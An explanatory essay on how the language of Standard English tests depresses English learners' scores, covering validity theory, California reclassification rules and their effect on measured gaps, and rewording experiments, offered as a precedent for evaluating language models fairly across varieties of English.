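# English learners' scores on Standard English tests as a precedent for judging language models fairly across varieties of English

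## What would it mean for a test to penalise someone unfairly for their English?

In American schools, an English learner is a student classified as not yet proficient in English. Schools remove the label, or "reclassify" the student, once the student shows proficiency. English learners in California and elsewhere score far below their classmates on tests in Standard English, the variety used in schools, publishing and most examinations. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to work out how much of that gap reflects what the students know and how much comes from the language of the test. People who evaluate language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face a related problem, because a model may get too low a score when a question, or the model's own answer, is in another variety of English. The school research is much older, so its concepts are the natural place to start.

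A four-sentence problem from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test of American schoolchildren, illustrates the difficulty. For lunch at school each day, Sam buys juice for 50 cents, a sandwich for 90 cents and fruit for 35 cents. His mother "has only $1.00 bills". The student must find the least number of bills that will pay for five days of lunches. One lunch costs $1.75 and five cost $8.75, so the answer is nine.

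A student can get this problem wrong by multiplying badly or forgetting to round up, but also while doing the arithmetic correctly. Solano-Flores and Trumbull (2003), in *Examining Language in Context*, describe what happened when researchers had fourth and fifth graders, some of them English learners, read the problem aloud and explain their reasoning. The original wording has Sam "purchase" his lunch, a word many of the children didn't know, though many worked it out. Some read "least" as "last". Many took "only" to limit how many bills the mother had, not what kind. Some children from poor families added up the price of the lunch and then removed items to see what a single dollar would buy. On an answer sheet, a wrong answer reached in any of these ways looks the same as one caused by bad multiplication.

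Something besides English also affected how children read the "only" sentence. In a comparison that included no English learners, 84% of white children from well-off suburbs read it as intended, against 56% of American Indian children and 52% of African American children from low-income areas. Solano-Flores and Trumbull suspect that children's experience of going without shapes how they read the sentence, though they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate poverty from reading skill. So a wrong answer to this question may come from difficulty with arithmetic or vocabulary, or from a child's experience of money, and we cannot tell which from the mark.

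### What a score is supposed to mean

Testing specialists take much of their vocabulary for this problem from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), and from the profession's rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, three American bodies have published the rulebook together since 1966: the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The latest edition, from 2014, is still in use. A committee to revise it has existed since June 2024, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The programme of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a joint session on the revision for April 2026, and AERA and NCME were still inviting comments on proposed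 changes in the same series of sessions.

Its first chapter, *Validity*, defines a construct as "the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure". Mathematics achievement is a construct, and so is anxiety. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. It follows that no test is valid in itself. A school might use one maths paper to place students in courses, to award diplomas or to advise on college admission, and each use needs its own evidence. If a teacher takes the lunch problem as a measure of arithmetic, a child's trouble with "least" spoils the measurement. If the teacher wants to know whether the child can follow maths lessons in English, the trouble is part of the answer. (Which of these a given test ought to measure is a separate argument.)

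Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), names two ways in which a score can fail to mean what its users think it means. The first is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something the test is not meant to measure. It can make a test too hard for some people. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with heavy reading requirements, which produces "invalidly low" scores for poor readers and people with limited English. The *Standards* give nearly the same example, a maths test that relies too much on reading skills English learners may lack. Construct-irrelevant variance can also make a test too easy, as when some students already know a reading passage well.

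The opposite fault is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of what it should measure. A reading test with too narrow a range of passages has this fault. So might a maths test with every word removed to be fair to English learners. It would still test arithmetic, but it would no longer show whether a student can turn a situation like Sam's into a calculation, which most maths teachers would want to know. Messick held that every assessment has both faults, so anyone who changes a test's language to reduce one has to watch for the other.

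### The score as a sum

Classical test theory, the textbook mathematics of test scores, begins with the equation X = T + E. The observed score X is a true score T plus an error E. Brennan (2021), in *Measurement Models*, calls the equation "extraordinarily simple", and for questions of language it is a little too simple. "True score" is a misleading name: it means the average that a student would get over many sittings of equivalent tests. A student who misreads the same sort of sentence at every sitting has that loss built into the average. *Reliability* (2004), a reference article from the publisher SAGE, separates the two things, distinguishing random error from the systematic error that comes from constructs nobody set out to measure. With language as the systematic part, the equation becomes

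X = S + L + E

S is the score the student's target skill would merit if language were no obstacle. L is the effect of the test's language demand on the score. It is zero for a student who reads the questions easily and negative for one who does not. E is luck, good or bad, such as a correct guess or a poor night's sleep.

Suppose a maths test has 40 questions, of which 20 are bare calculations and 20 are word problems. Ana and Ben are equally good at maths, and each can solve 80% of the questions of either type once they understand them, so S is 32 for both. Ben reads English without trouble. Ana is still learning it and misreads five of the word problems, four of which she would otherwise have solved, so her L is −4. Leaving luck aside, Ben scores 32 and Ana 28. On any one day, luck may hide part of the difference. If Ben drops a point and Ana gains one, they score 31 and 29, and the gap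 looks half its real size. Over many sittings, the luck averages out and the four-point gap remains.

For this reason, a test can be reliable and still be unfair. A reliable test gives roughly the same result when repeated, and this one could be extremely reliable while lowering Ana's score by four points every time. Messick's definition allows for this by describing construct-irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance".

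Now add Carla, who reads English well but can solve only 70% of the questions.

| Student | Skill (S) | Language effect (L) | Calculations, of 20 | Word problems, of 20 | Total, leaving luck aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 32 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Ana | 32 | −4 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Carla | 28 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

Ana and Carla both scored 28, so a school that treats the total as a measure of maths would put them in the same remedial class. That may suit Carla but would waste Ana's time. The breakdown by type of question doesn't settle whether Ana's difficulty is with English, because a fluent reader who calculates well but is bad at setting up problems would have the same profile. A better check would be to rewrite the word problems in plainer English and see whose scores improve.

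The effect of language is more complicated than the fixed deduction per student that the equation suggests. Solano-Flores and Trumbull report a small study in which English learners answered the same three science questions in English and in their native language. On average, the language of the test made no difference. Yet 42% of the variation in scores among the 26 Mandarin speakers, and 13% among the 18 Spanish speakers, came from individual students doing better in English on some questions and in their native language on others. These percentages are rough because there were so few students and questions, but they suggest that L depends on the student and the question together, and that it can be substantial in individual cases even when it averages near zero.

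### Variety, learner English and mistake

"Bad English" is a label that people attach to three different things, and they affect scores differently.

*She be working on Fridays* is a sentence in African American English, a non-standard variety, which means it has its own grammar that differs from that of Standard English. The bare "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means that she usually works on Fridays. Speakers do not use it for something happening now, so *She be working right now* would be odd in African American English too. Speakers who use this "be" correctly are following a rule that Standard English does not have.

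*I live here since three years* is non-native English, meaning English learned after another language. A German speaker might well write it, because German uses the present tense for a state that began in the past and continues. The pattern is predictable from the first language and can last for decades in people who are otherwise fluent.

*She put the book the on table* is a plain mistake. No variety of English has that word order, and whoever typed it would fix it on a second reading.

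Other cases are harder to classify than these examples. *She walk to school* could be African American English, which often leaves off the final "-s", or it could be written by a Mandarin speaker, whose first language does not mark verbs for person, or it could be a typing slip by someone who writes Standard English. A grader who sees only that sentence cannot tell which. A whole population's English can also change category over time. Most early speakers of English in Singapore learned it as a second language, but Singaporean English is now a variety with its own rules and native speakers.

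In the equation, slips behave much like luck, because they occur irregularly and roughly cancel out over a long enough test. Features of a variety or of a first language recur across answers. If they lose the test taker points, they do so every time, and that loss belongs in L.

### How language models get their scores

Messick's account of validity covers more than examinations. He used "score" to mean any summary of consistent behaviour, and he explicitly included the attributes of objects and institutions as well as people. His concepts therefore apply fairly easily to language models, although the methods of producing the score differ.

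Many scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. If each task has one correct answer, a letter or a number, a program compares the model's answers with a key and reports the percentage correct. Fixed keys do not work for essays, advice or conversation, so developers also use human raters, who typically read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Human raters are slow and expensive, so an automated judge can replace them. This is a language model that receives the request, the answer and grading instructions, and returns a mark or a preference.

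Developers train a reward model on many human preferences to predict, as a single number, how much people would like a given answer. They then use that number to train another language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. A biased reward model changes how the trained model writes, because that model learns to avoid whatever scores poorly, whereas a biased benchmark only gives a misleading report about a model.

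In all of these procedures, as in a school test, the variety of English can affect the score through the question, the answer or the grader.

In the lunch problem, the difficulty comes from the wording of the test question. The student has the skill but never gets to use it, because the wording leads them to work on the wrong problem. For a language model, the situation is usually reversed. Benchmark questions are mostly in Standard English, which models handle best, but the same model may do worse when a user puts the same problem in African American English or a learner's English.

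Limited English can affect an answer when someone knows the material but cannot explain it in writing. A student who understands why the mother needs nine bills may write one vague line where a fluent classmate writes four clear ones. Even a fair grader may then have too little evidence to tell that the student understands.

A grader can also penalise someone unfairly when the content of their answer is clear. "He need nine dollar, because eight is not enough" is a correct and complete answer to the lunch problem, and if a maths teacher takes off a mark for its English, the fault is in the grading. The *Standards* treat this as an ordinary question of validity and say that those who run a test should check that its judges apply only the intended criteria. Their example is handwriting, which has no bearing on the content of an essay. Automated judges and reward models need the same check.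 Even a simple program that compares answers with a key can fail it, if the key contains "9" and the program does not recognise "nine dollar".

We can tell whether a low mark comes from the answer's content or from the grader's response to its English by rewriting the answer in Standard English, without adding or removing content, and having it graded again. If the mark goes up, the grader was responding to the language.

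### When a gap is unfair

Irrelevant language makes a score less valid, but it makes the score unfair only when it hinders some people more than others. ETS makes this distinction in its guidance on reviewing tests for fairness, where it writes that irrelevant content "may or may not be fair". The lunch problem would have been a bad question but not an unfair one if it had confused every child equally.

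Test makers did not always regard fairness as their responsibility. In the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (2025), Anne Davidson compares the last two editions of the *Standards*. The 1999 edition, Davidson finds, left most of the question of fairness to others, citing a lack of consensus about what fairness was. The 2014 edition made fairness a foundation of testing, alongside validity and reliability. Its central idea of fairness is access. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) quotes it as saying that test takers should have an "unobstructed opportunity" to show where they stand on the construct. Fairness in this sense requires removing obstacles but does not require equal results.

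A gap between two groups' average scores does not prove that a test is unfair. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) made this point after a request that the University of California stop using admissions tests, comparing critics of the tests to people who blame a thermometer for global warming. That comparison holds only if the tests measure accurately. NCME attributed the gaps to unequal schooling, which is a plausible explanation but does not rule out the possibility that the tests add to them. The passage NCME quoted from the *Standards* is more careful. It says that a gap does not by itself indicate bias, but that it "should trigger heightened scrutiny" for possible sources of bias.

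The equation shows why we have to examine more than the gap in scores. Luck averages out over large groups, so the difference between two average scores is the difference in S plus the difference in L. A gap of four points could come entirely from skill, entirely from language or from any mixture of the two. Messick considered telling these apart a major practical concern because they call for different remedies. A gap in L is a fault in the measurement that test makers should investigate, while a gap in S is a matter for social policy.

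Limited English can lower both what an English learner knows and how well she can show it on a test, so the two effects are unusually hard to separate. A child who has spent two years in maths lessons taught in a language she half understood may have learned less maths than her classmates. If so, her low score results from her English but still measures her maths correctly, and rewording the test would not raise it.

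## How large is the gap, and how much of it comes from who is counted?

California's public schools enrol about 5.8 million students, and just over a million of them are English learners, according to Getting Down to Facts' *Student Outcomes in California*. The news site Stocktonia explains that children are classified as English learners if they speak another language at home and do not show on a state test that they can already read, write and speak English. The test is the English Language Proficiency Assessments for California, or ELPAC. Children who speak another language at home but pass the test at the start are called "initially fluent" and are never counted as English learners. English learners who later qualify as fluent are "reclassified". Students who speak only English at home are "English only".

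Most of these students also take the state's achievement tests. *California's K–12 Test Scores* (Ugo and Assan, 2026), a fact sheet from the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), gives the share of each group that met the state standard in 2025.

| Group | English | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 10% | 11% | 3% |
| English only | 53% | 41% | 37% |
| Reclassified | 60% | 41% | 33% |
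| Initially fluent | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| All students | 49% | 37% | 33% |

English learners are 43 percentage points behind English-only students in English, 30 behind in maths and 34 behind in science. KQED's *California School Test Scores Up, but Just a Little* (2026) reports statewide totals for 2026 of 49.3% in English, 38.5% in maths and 36% in science. The rise in statewide scores was small compared with the gaps between the two groups.

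The national test, NAEP, shows similar results. The California Department of Education's *State Accountability Report Card* (2026) gives the state's 2024 scores. In reading, 3% of English learners in fourth grade and 2% in eighth grade reached the "Proficient" level, compared with a little under 30% of all students in both grades. In maths, 11% of English learners reached that level in fourth grade, compared with 35% of all students, and 3% did in eighth grade, compared with about a quarter. The gaps would be wider if English learners were compared with English-only students, because "all students" includes English learners.

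Reclassified and initially fluent students also grew up with another language at home, yet in the state results both groups score higher on the English test than students who speak only English. This is mostly because of the rules for entering and leaving the English learner group.

### A group that its best students leave

Schools intend the English learner label to be temporary. Kappan's *Accountability for English Learners* contrasts it with race or ethnicity, which do not change as a child learns. Students join the group because their English is weak and leave once it is strong, so the group's average score can stay low even while every student in it improves.

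Suppose a small school has six grades, with one student in each who started out as an English learner. The school scores each student's English against the standard for her grade, so a score rises only when a student gains on that standard. English-only students score 70 in every grade. Learners start at 10, gain 10 points a year, and are no longer counted as learners once they reach 50.

Suppose this year's English learners score 10, 20, 30 and 40. Their average is 25, 45 points below their classmates' average. Over the next year each gains 10 points. The student who had 40 reaches 50 and leaves the group, and a newcomer joins at 10, so the scores are again 10, 20, 30 and 40. The gap is still 45 points, even though all four original students improved.

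Now suppose the school gets better at teaching English, and learners gain 15 points a year until they catch up with their classmates at 70. They leave the group after three years instead of four. The students still in it score 10, 25 and 40, which also average 25.

| | Learners gain 10 points a year | Learners gain 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of current learners | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 25, 40 |
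| Scores of former learners | 50, 60 | 55, 70, 70 |
| Gap for current learners | 45 | 45 |
| Gap for current and former learners together | 35 | 25 |

The better teaching changes the gap only when the school counts former English learners along with current ones.

Something similar happened in California between 2005 and 2010, according to Saunders and Marcelletti's study of the state's English results, which PACE's *The Gap That Can’t Go Away* (2013) summarises. The gap between English-only students and everyone who had started as a learner narrowed from 26 points to 22. The reclassified share of that group rose from 30% to 42%, and the students who had left learner status were doing better. Over the same years, the gap between English-only students and current learners widened from 38 points to 42, so an official who looked only at current learners would have concluded that things were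 getting worse.

### Three ways to draw the group

The fact sheet by Ugo and Assan also compares students who had ever been English learners with those who never had been. In 2025, 37% of the first group met the standard in English, against 55% of the second. In maths, the figures were 26% and 43%. Including former learners therefore narrows the English gap from 43 points to 18 and the maths gap from 30 to 16 (PPIC's figure; the rounded percentages give 17).

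That change reflects differences in both groups. Adding reclassified students raises the learners' figure from 10% to 37%. The comparison group's figure also rises, from 53% to 55%, because "never" learners include initially fluent students as well as English-only students. The gap between current and reclassified learners combined and English-only students is 16 points.

England defines the group differently again. Its schools record whether a pupil has grown up with a language other than English at home, and this record doesn't change as the pupil's English improves. A teenager who arrived last month with no English is in the same category as one who was born in London and speaks it fluently. This group has in recent years averaged slightly higher than pupils whose first language is English on GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16, according to Department for Education results.

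We can roughly regroup California's students as England does by combining initially fluent students with current and former learners. We estimate from the published percentages that about 43% of this larger group met the standard in English in 2025, compared with 53% of English-only students. Rounding in those percentages could move the estimate by a few points either way. The same test results therefore give a gap of 43 points, 18 points or about 10, depending on who counts as a learner.

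The right figure depends on the question. The combined figure is the best guide to how children who start school with limited English eventually do. But whether a test's language holds students back is mostly a question about current learners, because students who now read English easily lose little or nothing to the wording. A broad average can hide current learners' losses. England's, which includes fluent bilingual pupils, would look fine even if newcomers were losing many marks to language, as long as enough of the fluent pupils were doing well.

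### Who decides when a student leaves

The example school has so far had one clear exit rule, but California has used four criteria to decide when a student can leave the group: a high enough score on the ELPAC, a favourable evaluation by a teacher, consultation with the parents, and basic skills comparable to those of proficient students of the same age. According to *Academic Gatekeeping of English Learner-Classified Students*, students must meet all four, and districts decide for themselves how to apply most of them.

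Many districts use the same state English test that produces the figures in the table above for the basic skills criterion. PPIC's *California’s English Learners Face District Roadblocks to English Fluency* (2026) reports survey responses from 342 districts. Of those that used the state test for fifth-graders, 48% required learners to meet the full standard and another 3% required more. Only 56% of English-proficient fifth-graders met the standard in 2025, so a learner in one of these districts could speak and read English well and still stay in the English learner group because of her score on this test.

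This makes the strong results of reclassified students less impressive. If a district reclassifies students only when they pass the English test, reclassified students will have high pass rates on it. They lead English-only students by seven points in English, but they have no lead in maths and are four points behind in science, which is about what we would expect if districts had selected them for their English.

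Districts also keep many students classified as English learners after they have passed the ELPAC. The Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2555* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators, summarizes the evidence. In one statewide study of children who started kindergarten together, 72% of the English learners had reached proficiency by the end of fifth grade, but barely 50% had been reclassified. Students reclassified in 2024–25 had waited an average of 229 days after a qualifying score, and a tenth had waited 532 days or longer. Some of the reasons for keeping students in the group have little to do with English. When teachers evaluated students for reclassification, 38% of districts considered homework and 62% considered class participation. Home language also matters. In one district, eligible Latino fourth-graders were 20% less likely to be reclassified than eligible Chinese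 fourth-graders.

The legislature has replaced this system with AB 2555, which became law on 27 September 2026. The four old criteria lapse on 1 July 2027. Under the new rule, a student who reaches the required ELPAC score in 2025–26 or any later year must be reclassified, and the state education department itself will record the change (CalMatters, *AB 2555*, 2026). From July 2028, students with disabilities who fall one level short will be able to qualify through alternative coursework.

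The new law can change the measured gap without changing what any student knows. Suppose 10 of 100 current learners and 60 of 100 former learners meet the standard in English. Eight of the current learners already have the ELPAC score they need, but their district hasn't reclassified them, and four of those eight meet the English standard. The new law makes all eight former learners. The share meeting the standard then falls from 10% to 6.5% among current learners (6 of 92) and from 60% to 59% among former learners (64 of 108), although the combined figure is still 70 of 200. The gap between current learners and English-only students grows from 43 points to more than 46.

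These numbers are invented, but the direction of the shift is probably right, because the students who leave will usually have better English than those who stay. The shift could be large. When Michigan moved from manual to automatic reclassification, the reclassification rate among eligible students rose by 35 percentage points, according to PPIC's *Accelerating English Learner Progress by Improving Reclassification*. Anyone who compares California's current learners in 2026 with those in 2028 will be comparing groups chosen in different ways.

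The law may also affect learning, since students who leave the group lose their language support and may gain access to harder courses. The evidence on this conflicts. *Reclassifying English Learners* (Ma and Winters, 2025) found that Indiana students' results dropped substantially just after reclassification and did not recover. Some drop is to be expected, because students who have just cleared a cut-off were, on average, a bit lucky on the day of the test. *Rethinking English Learner Reclassification in California* (Faulkner-Bond, 2026) found that students with the required ELPAC score did equally well whether they stayed in the group or left. California plans an evaluation by 2032. The bill's April version would have had the evaluators follow everyone ever classified as an English learner, so that changes in who leaves the group would not affect who is counted.

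### Poverty and disability

English learners are also poorer, on average, than English-only students, and poor students get lower scores whatever language they speak. Poverty is therefore a confounder that would produce part of the gap by itself. In 2025, 38% of California's low-income students met the standard in English, compared with 68% of other students, according to Ugo and Assan. In maths, the figures were 26% and 58%.

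To estimate how much of the gap poverty could explain, suppose that 85% of English learners and 55% of English-only students came from low-income families (made-up shares). Multiplying this difference of 30 percentage points by the 30-point effect of low income on the English results gives a gap of 9 points, even if language made no difference. That is about a fifth of the 43-point gap for current learners. If current and former learners together were poorer than everyone else by the same amount, poverty would account for half of their 18-point gap.

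This sum probably overstates the effect of poverty in one way and understates it in another. Low-income students include most of the English learners, so some of the 30-point income effect is an effect of language. But the low-income category is also broad. The California Department of Education's *2025 Assessment Data Release FAQs* count 65% of tested students as socioeconomically disadvantaged, and some of their families will be far poorer than others. If English learners are mostly among the poorest, comparing them with other disadvantaged students doesn't remove all of the effect of poverty.

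Faulkner-Bond's study made a more careful comparison, using data on more than 3 million students. English learners who had reached the required ELPAC score did at least as well on the state English test as English-only students of similar income, parental education and disability status. For these students, at least, there is no remaining gap to attribute to language.

That result covers only a small part of the group. In 2024–25, 142,895 of 928,927 English learners, or about 15%, reached proficiency, according to the California Department of Education's *State Accountability Report Card*. The result also partly reflects selection, because the ELPAC and the state English test both measure reading, and students chosen for a high score on one will tend to do well on the other. For the remaining 85%, matching students by income cannot separate weak maths from weak English. Separating them takes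 experiments that vary the wording of the questions.

By the end of secondary school, English learners' average score reflects disability as well as English. Nearly 18% of California's English learners have an individualised education programme, the plan that American schools write for a student with a disability. PPIC puts the figure at 28% among long-term English learners. A student whose disability affects reading may struggle to pass the ELPAC for reasons that have little to do with learning a second language, so she remains in the group while others leave it.

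### Percentages above a line

All the gaps so far are differences in the percentage of students above some cut-off, and these depend heavily on where the cut-off is. In California's 2026 science results, 36% of students were proficient. The governor's announcement, which *California Test Scores Rise for Third Straight Year* (2026) reprints, gave a figure of 86.5%, which includes students one level down, at "Developing".

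The choice of cutoff score affects the gap between groups as well as the share of students who reach it. In California, 26% of all students and 3% of English learners reached Proficient or higher in eighth-grade maths on NAEP, a gap of 23 percentage points. For Basic or higher, the figures were 54% and 11%, a gap of 43 points. The test and the students are the same, but the gap is smaller at the higher cutoff because most students in both groups score below it.

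Researchers usually avoid this by comparing averages and expressing the difference in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students score within one standard deviation of the average. When only percentages are available, we can estimate the gap by assuming a bell curve. If 26% of one group and 3% of the other score above the same line, that line is 0.64 standard deviations above the first group's average and 1.88 above the second's, so the averages are about 1.88 − 0.64 = 1.24 standard deviations apart. The same calculation at the Basic level gives 1.33, so the gaps of 23 and 43 percentage points are nearly the same size when measured in standard deviations.

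The conversion assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true. In fourth-grade reading, it gives a gap of 0.9 standard deviations at the Basic line and 1.3 at the Proficient line, so published averages and standard deviations are a better source where they exist. But even a rough conversion can change which subject has the larger gap. On California's 2025 state tests, the gap between English learners and English-only students is 43 points in English and 34 in science, but about 1.4 standard deviations in English and 1.5 in science.

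Percentages are just as unreliable for measuring change. If every student in California improved by a fifth of a standard deviation in English, the share of English-only students meeting the standard would rise from 53% to about 61%, and the share of English learners from 10% to about 14%. The difference between the groups' average scores would stay the same, but the gap in percentages would widen from 43 points to about 47 because a larger share of English-only students started just below the standard.

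In the results that Saunders and Marcelletti studied, the proficiency cut-off could account for all of the apparent widening of the gap between English-only students and current learners, from 38 percentage points to 42. The percentages in PACE's summary imply that about 50% of English-only students and 12% of current learners were proficient in 2005, compared with 60% and 18% in 2010. That is a gap of roughly 1.2 standard deviations in both years. The gap for current and former learners together still shrinks when measured this way, from about 0.7 standard deviations to a little under 0.6.

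## Does simpler test language close the gap?

Researchers rewrite test questions in simpler English, keeping the task the same, to find out how much of the gap comes from the wording. They call this linguistic modification. It is one kind of accommodation, a change to how students take a test that aims to remove an irrelevant obstacle. Other accommodations include extra time, glossaries and translated questions.

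As Tindal (2025) explains in *Rethinking "Standardization" for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*, under the *Standards* an accommodation keeps scores comparable, while a "modification" makes the test measure only part of the construct. A successful linguistic modification is therefore an accommodation, despite its name.

### Differential boost

If English learners score higher on a reworded maths test, the old wording may have lowered their scores. But the rewriting may also have made the maths easier, or the old wording may have confused everybody. Researchers therefore give both versions to fluent students as well and compare the gains. The differential boost is how much more a change helps the affected group than everyone else.

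Suppose large groups of English learners like Ana and fluent students like Ben take the same 40-question test, but a random half of each group gets plainer word problems. The two groups are equally good at maths.

| | Original wording | Simpler wording | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 28 | 31 | 3 |
| Fluent students | 32 | 33 | 1 |

Differential boost = (31 − 28) − (33 − 32) = 2

The groups are four points apart on the original test and two points apart on the simpler one, so subtracting the gaps also gives two points. The boost is therefore how much the gap would shrink if everybody took the simpler test.

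Random assignment makes average skill (S) and luck (E) about the same in the groups taking each version. Any gain therefore comes from a change in the language effect (L), as long as the rewriting doesn't change the maths. If the rewriting does make the maths easier, fluent students should gain too, and subtracting their gain removes most of the error.

If simpler wording raises the scores of English learners and fluent students equally, Cohen, Tracy and Cohen (2017), in *On the Effectiveness of Pop-Up English Language Glossary Accommodations for EL Students*, interpret the result differently depending on the subject. On a maths test, a gain for fluent students suggests that everyone should get the simpler question, but on a test of English, it suggests that the change may have removed some of the skill the test is meant to measure.

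The boost can also mislead when one group's scores cannot rise much. Fluent students who already get nearly everything right have little to gain, so an easier test will seem to help English learners in particular. Learners who have never been taught the maths will get the question wrong however clearly it is worded.

### Twenty questions in Los Angeles

In *The Language Factor in Mathematics Tests*, Abedi and Lord (2001) tested simpler wording with 1,174 eighth-graders in the Los Angeles area. They took 20 questions from the national test and wrote a simpler version of each. Each student got one of two booklets at random, with ten questions in the original wording and ten in the simpler wording.

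They made seven kinds of change. The examples below are invented.

| What they changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon words outside maths | purchase | buy |
| Passive verbs | A sample was taken | Rosa took a sample |
| Long noun phrases | last year's school bus ticket price rise | the price rise |
| Conditional clauses | If Rosa sells five tickets, how much… | Rosa sells five tickets. How much… |
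| Relative clauses | a box that holds 12 eggs | The box holds 12 eggs |
| Complicated questions | Which of these is the best estimate of the number of… | About how many… |
| Abstract wording | A quantity increases by 20% | The price of a shirt goes up by 20% |

Most of these changes don't alter the arithmetic. The last may change how hard the math is, because some students find a percentage of a price easier to think about than a percentage of a quantity, regardless of their English.

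With the simpler wording, English learners got 0.165 more questions right out of ten, and proficient speakers got 0.144 more. The differential boost was therefore 0.021 of a question, or about one extra right answer for every 48 learners. If everyone had taken the simpler version, the gap of about 1.5 questions would have shrunk by a little over 1%.

Abedi and Lord tested whether the two groups gained by different amounts and found p = .556. If the rewording helped both groups equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think the rewording helped one group more than the other, though it does not prove that it helped both equally.

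The paper also gives the gains as percentages of each group's starting score, 3.7% for learners and 2.4% for proficient speakers, which makes the rewording look much more helpful to learners. These figures imply that learners started at about 4.5 right out of ten and proficient speakers at about 6.0, so the same gain is a larger percentage for learners. We could just as well express the gains as a share of the questions each group had been getting wrong, and then proficient speakers would show the larger gain.

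| | Original score, of 10 | Gain | Gain as a share of right answers | Gain as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | about 4.5 | 0.165 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Proficient speakers | about 6.0 | 0.144 | 2.4% | 3.6% |

If only English learners got the simpler test, the gap would shrink by their whole gain of 0.165, or about 11%. But most of that reduction would come from withholding the clearer questions from proficient speakers, who benefit from them almost as much.

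### The WestEd trial

Rewording did better in a larger and more careful trial, though how much better depends on the scoring. *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students* (Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2010) reports the trial, which the research organisation WestEd ran in California for the US Department of Education. Experts reviewed about 350 released maths questions to find those best suited to rewording. The team listened to nine students think aloud as they worked through candidate questions, and then ran a pilot. In the final trial, 4,617 seventh and eighth graders took 25 multiple-choice questions in either the original or the simpler wording. The two versions alternated in the pile of tests each class received.

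The English learners were all Spanish speakers, and the analysis left out beginners. Sato and colleagues split the students who weren't English learners into two groups by whether they had reached proficiency on the state's English test.

| | Original, of 25 | Simpler, of 25 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 8.40 | 9.16 | 0.76 |
| Others, not proficient on the English test | 10.23 | 10.69 | 0.46 |
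| Others, proficient on the English test | 15.59 | 15.63 | 0.04 |

Simpler wording raised learners' scores by 0.72 of a question more than it raised proficient students' scores, which is 10% of the gap between the two groups. The proficient students barely improved, even though they averaged well under full marks and had room to do so. We would expect this pattern if the original wording had been an obstacle for learners.

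The middle group, students who are not English learners but read and write English poorly by the state's standard, also gained. In one analysis, Sato and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this group's gain and the learners'. Difficult wording seems to trouble weak readers generally, so an experiment that compares learners with all their classmates will understate how much the wording matters.

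The complication is that Sato and colleagues scored the test in four ways. One was to count the right answers. The others used item response theory, a family of models that estimate a student's ability from her answers. In the simplest, the chance of a right answer depends only on the student's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The second model also allows some questions to separate strong students from weak ones more sharply than others. The third also accounts for guessing. In all three, the team set the effect of rewording on proficient students to zero, which is roughly consistent with the raw scores.

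| Scoring method | Learners' gain, in standard deviations | p-value for a difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number right | 0.15 | .057 |
| Difficulty only | 0.17 | .005 |
| Difficulty and sharpness | 0.12 | .15 |
| Difficulty, sharpness and guessing | 0.09 | .24 |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below .05, so only one of the four methods, the simplest model, produced a significant difference. Sato and colleagues suggest that this model is more precise than counting right answers, and that the sample may have been too small for the more complicated models. They may be right, but the simplest model also assumes that nobody guesses. Learners got about a third of the multiple-choice questions right, so a fair number of their right answers were probably guesses. The model also gives the same ability estimate to any two students who took the same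 version and got the same number right. Within each version, it ranks students exactly as a raw count would, and the drop in p from .057 to .005 comes mainly from how the model spaces out the scores.

The four methods' results differ less than the significance test suggests. Under all four, learners gained the most, and their extra gain closed between 7% and 10% of the gap between them and proficient students. A small real benefit seems most likely, though it would probably be smaller on an ordinary test because the team had picked questions that suited rewording. WestEd describes the result more confidently on its product page for *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students*, calling the reworded test "a more accurate assessment of their math skills".

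The consistency of students' answers gives that claim some support. Internal consistency, a standard measure from 0 to 1 of how closely answers to a test's questions agree with one another, rose from 0.61 to 0.68 for learners with the simpler wording and barely changed for proficient students (0.79 and 0.78). Clearer wording would have this effect if unfamiliar words had confused learners on some questions but not others. But scores close to what guessing would produce are also inconsistent, so part of the improvement may only reflect learners' scores moving slightly away from that level.

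### Pictures of a rubber hose

Rewording alone did even less on science questions. In *Targeted Linguistic Simplification of Science Test Items for English Learners*, Noble, Sireci and colleagues (2020) gave 20 questions from the Massachusetts fifth-grade science test to 310 English learners and 1,580 other students. Each student saw ten questions in their original form and ten in a simplified one. For some questions, the team changed only the language by replacing uncommon words, removing phrases such as "most likely" that make students compare all the choices, or making it unnecessary to look back for what "this change" meant. For others, they added pictures or followed suggestions from English learners they had interviewed.

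Three of the 20 changes clearly helped English learners, and they did little for other students. All three put pictures next to the answer choices. One of the questions asks which object is probably the most flexible: a ceramic dish, a wooden block, a short steel rod or a new rubber hose. A child may know that rubber bends and steel doesn't, but not know the words "rod" and "hose". Rewording the question wouldn't help her much, because the difficult words are in the answer choices.

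A picture could give too much away, for instance by showing the hose coiled up. The comparison group of fluent students helps check for this. If the picture had given too much away, they would have found the question easier too, and they did not.

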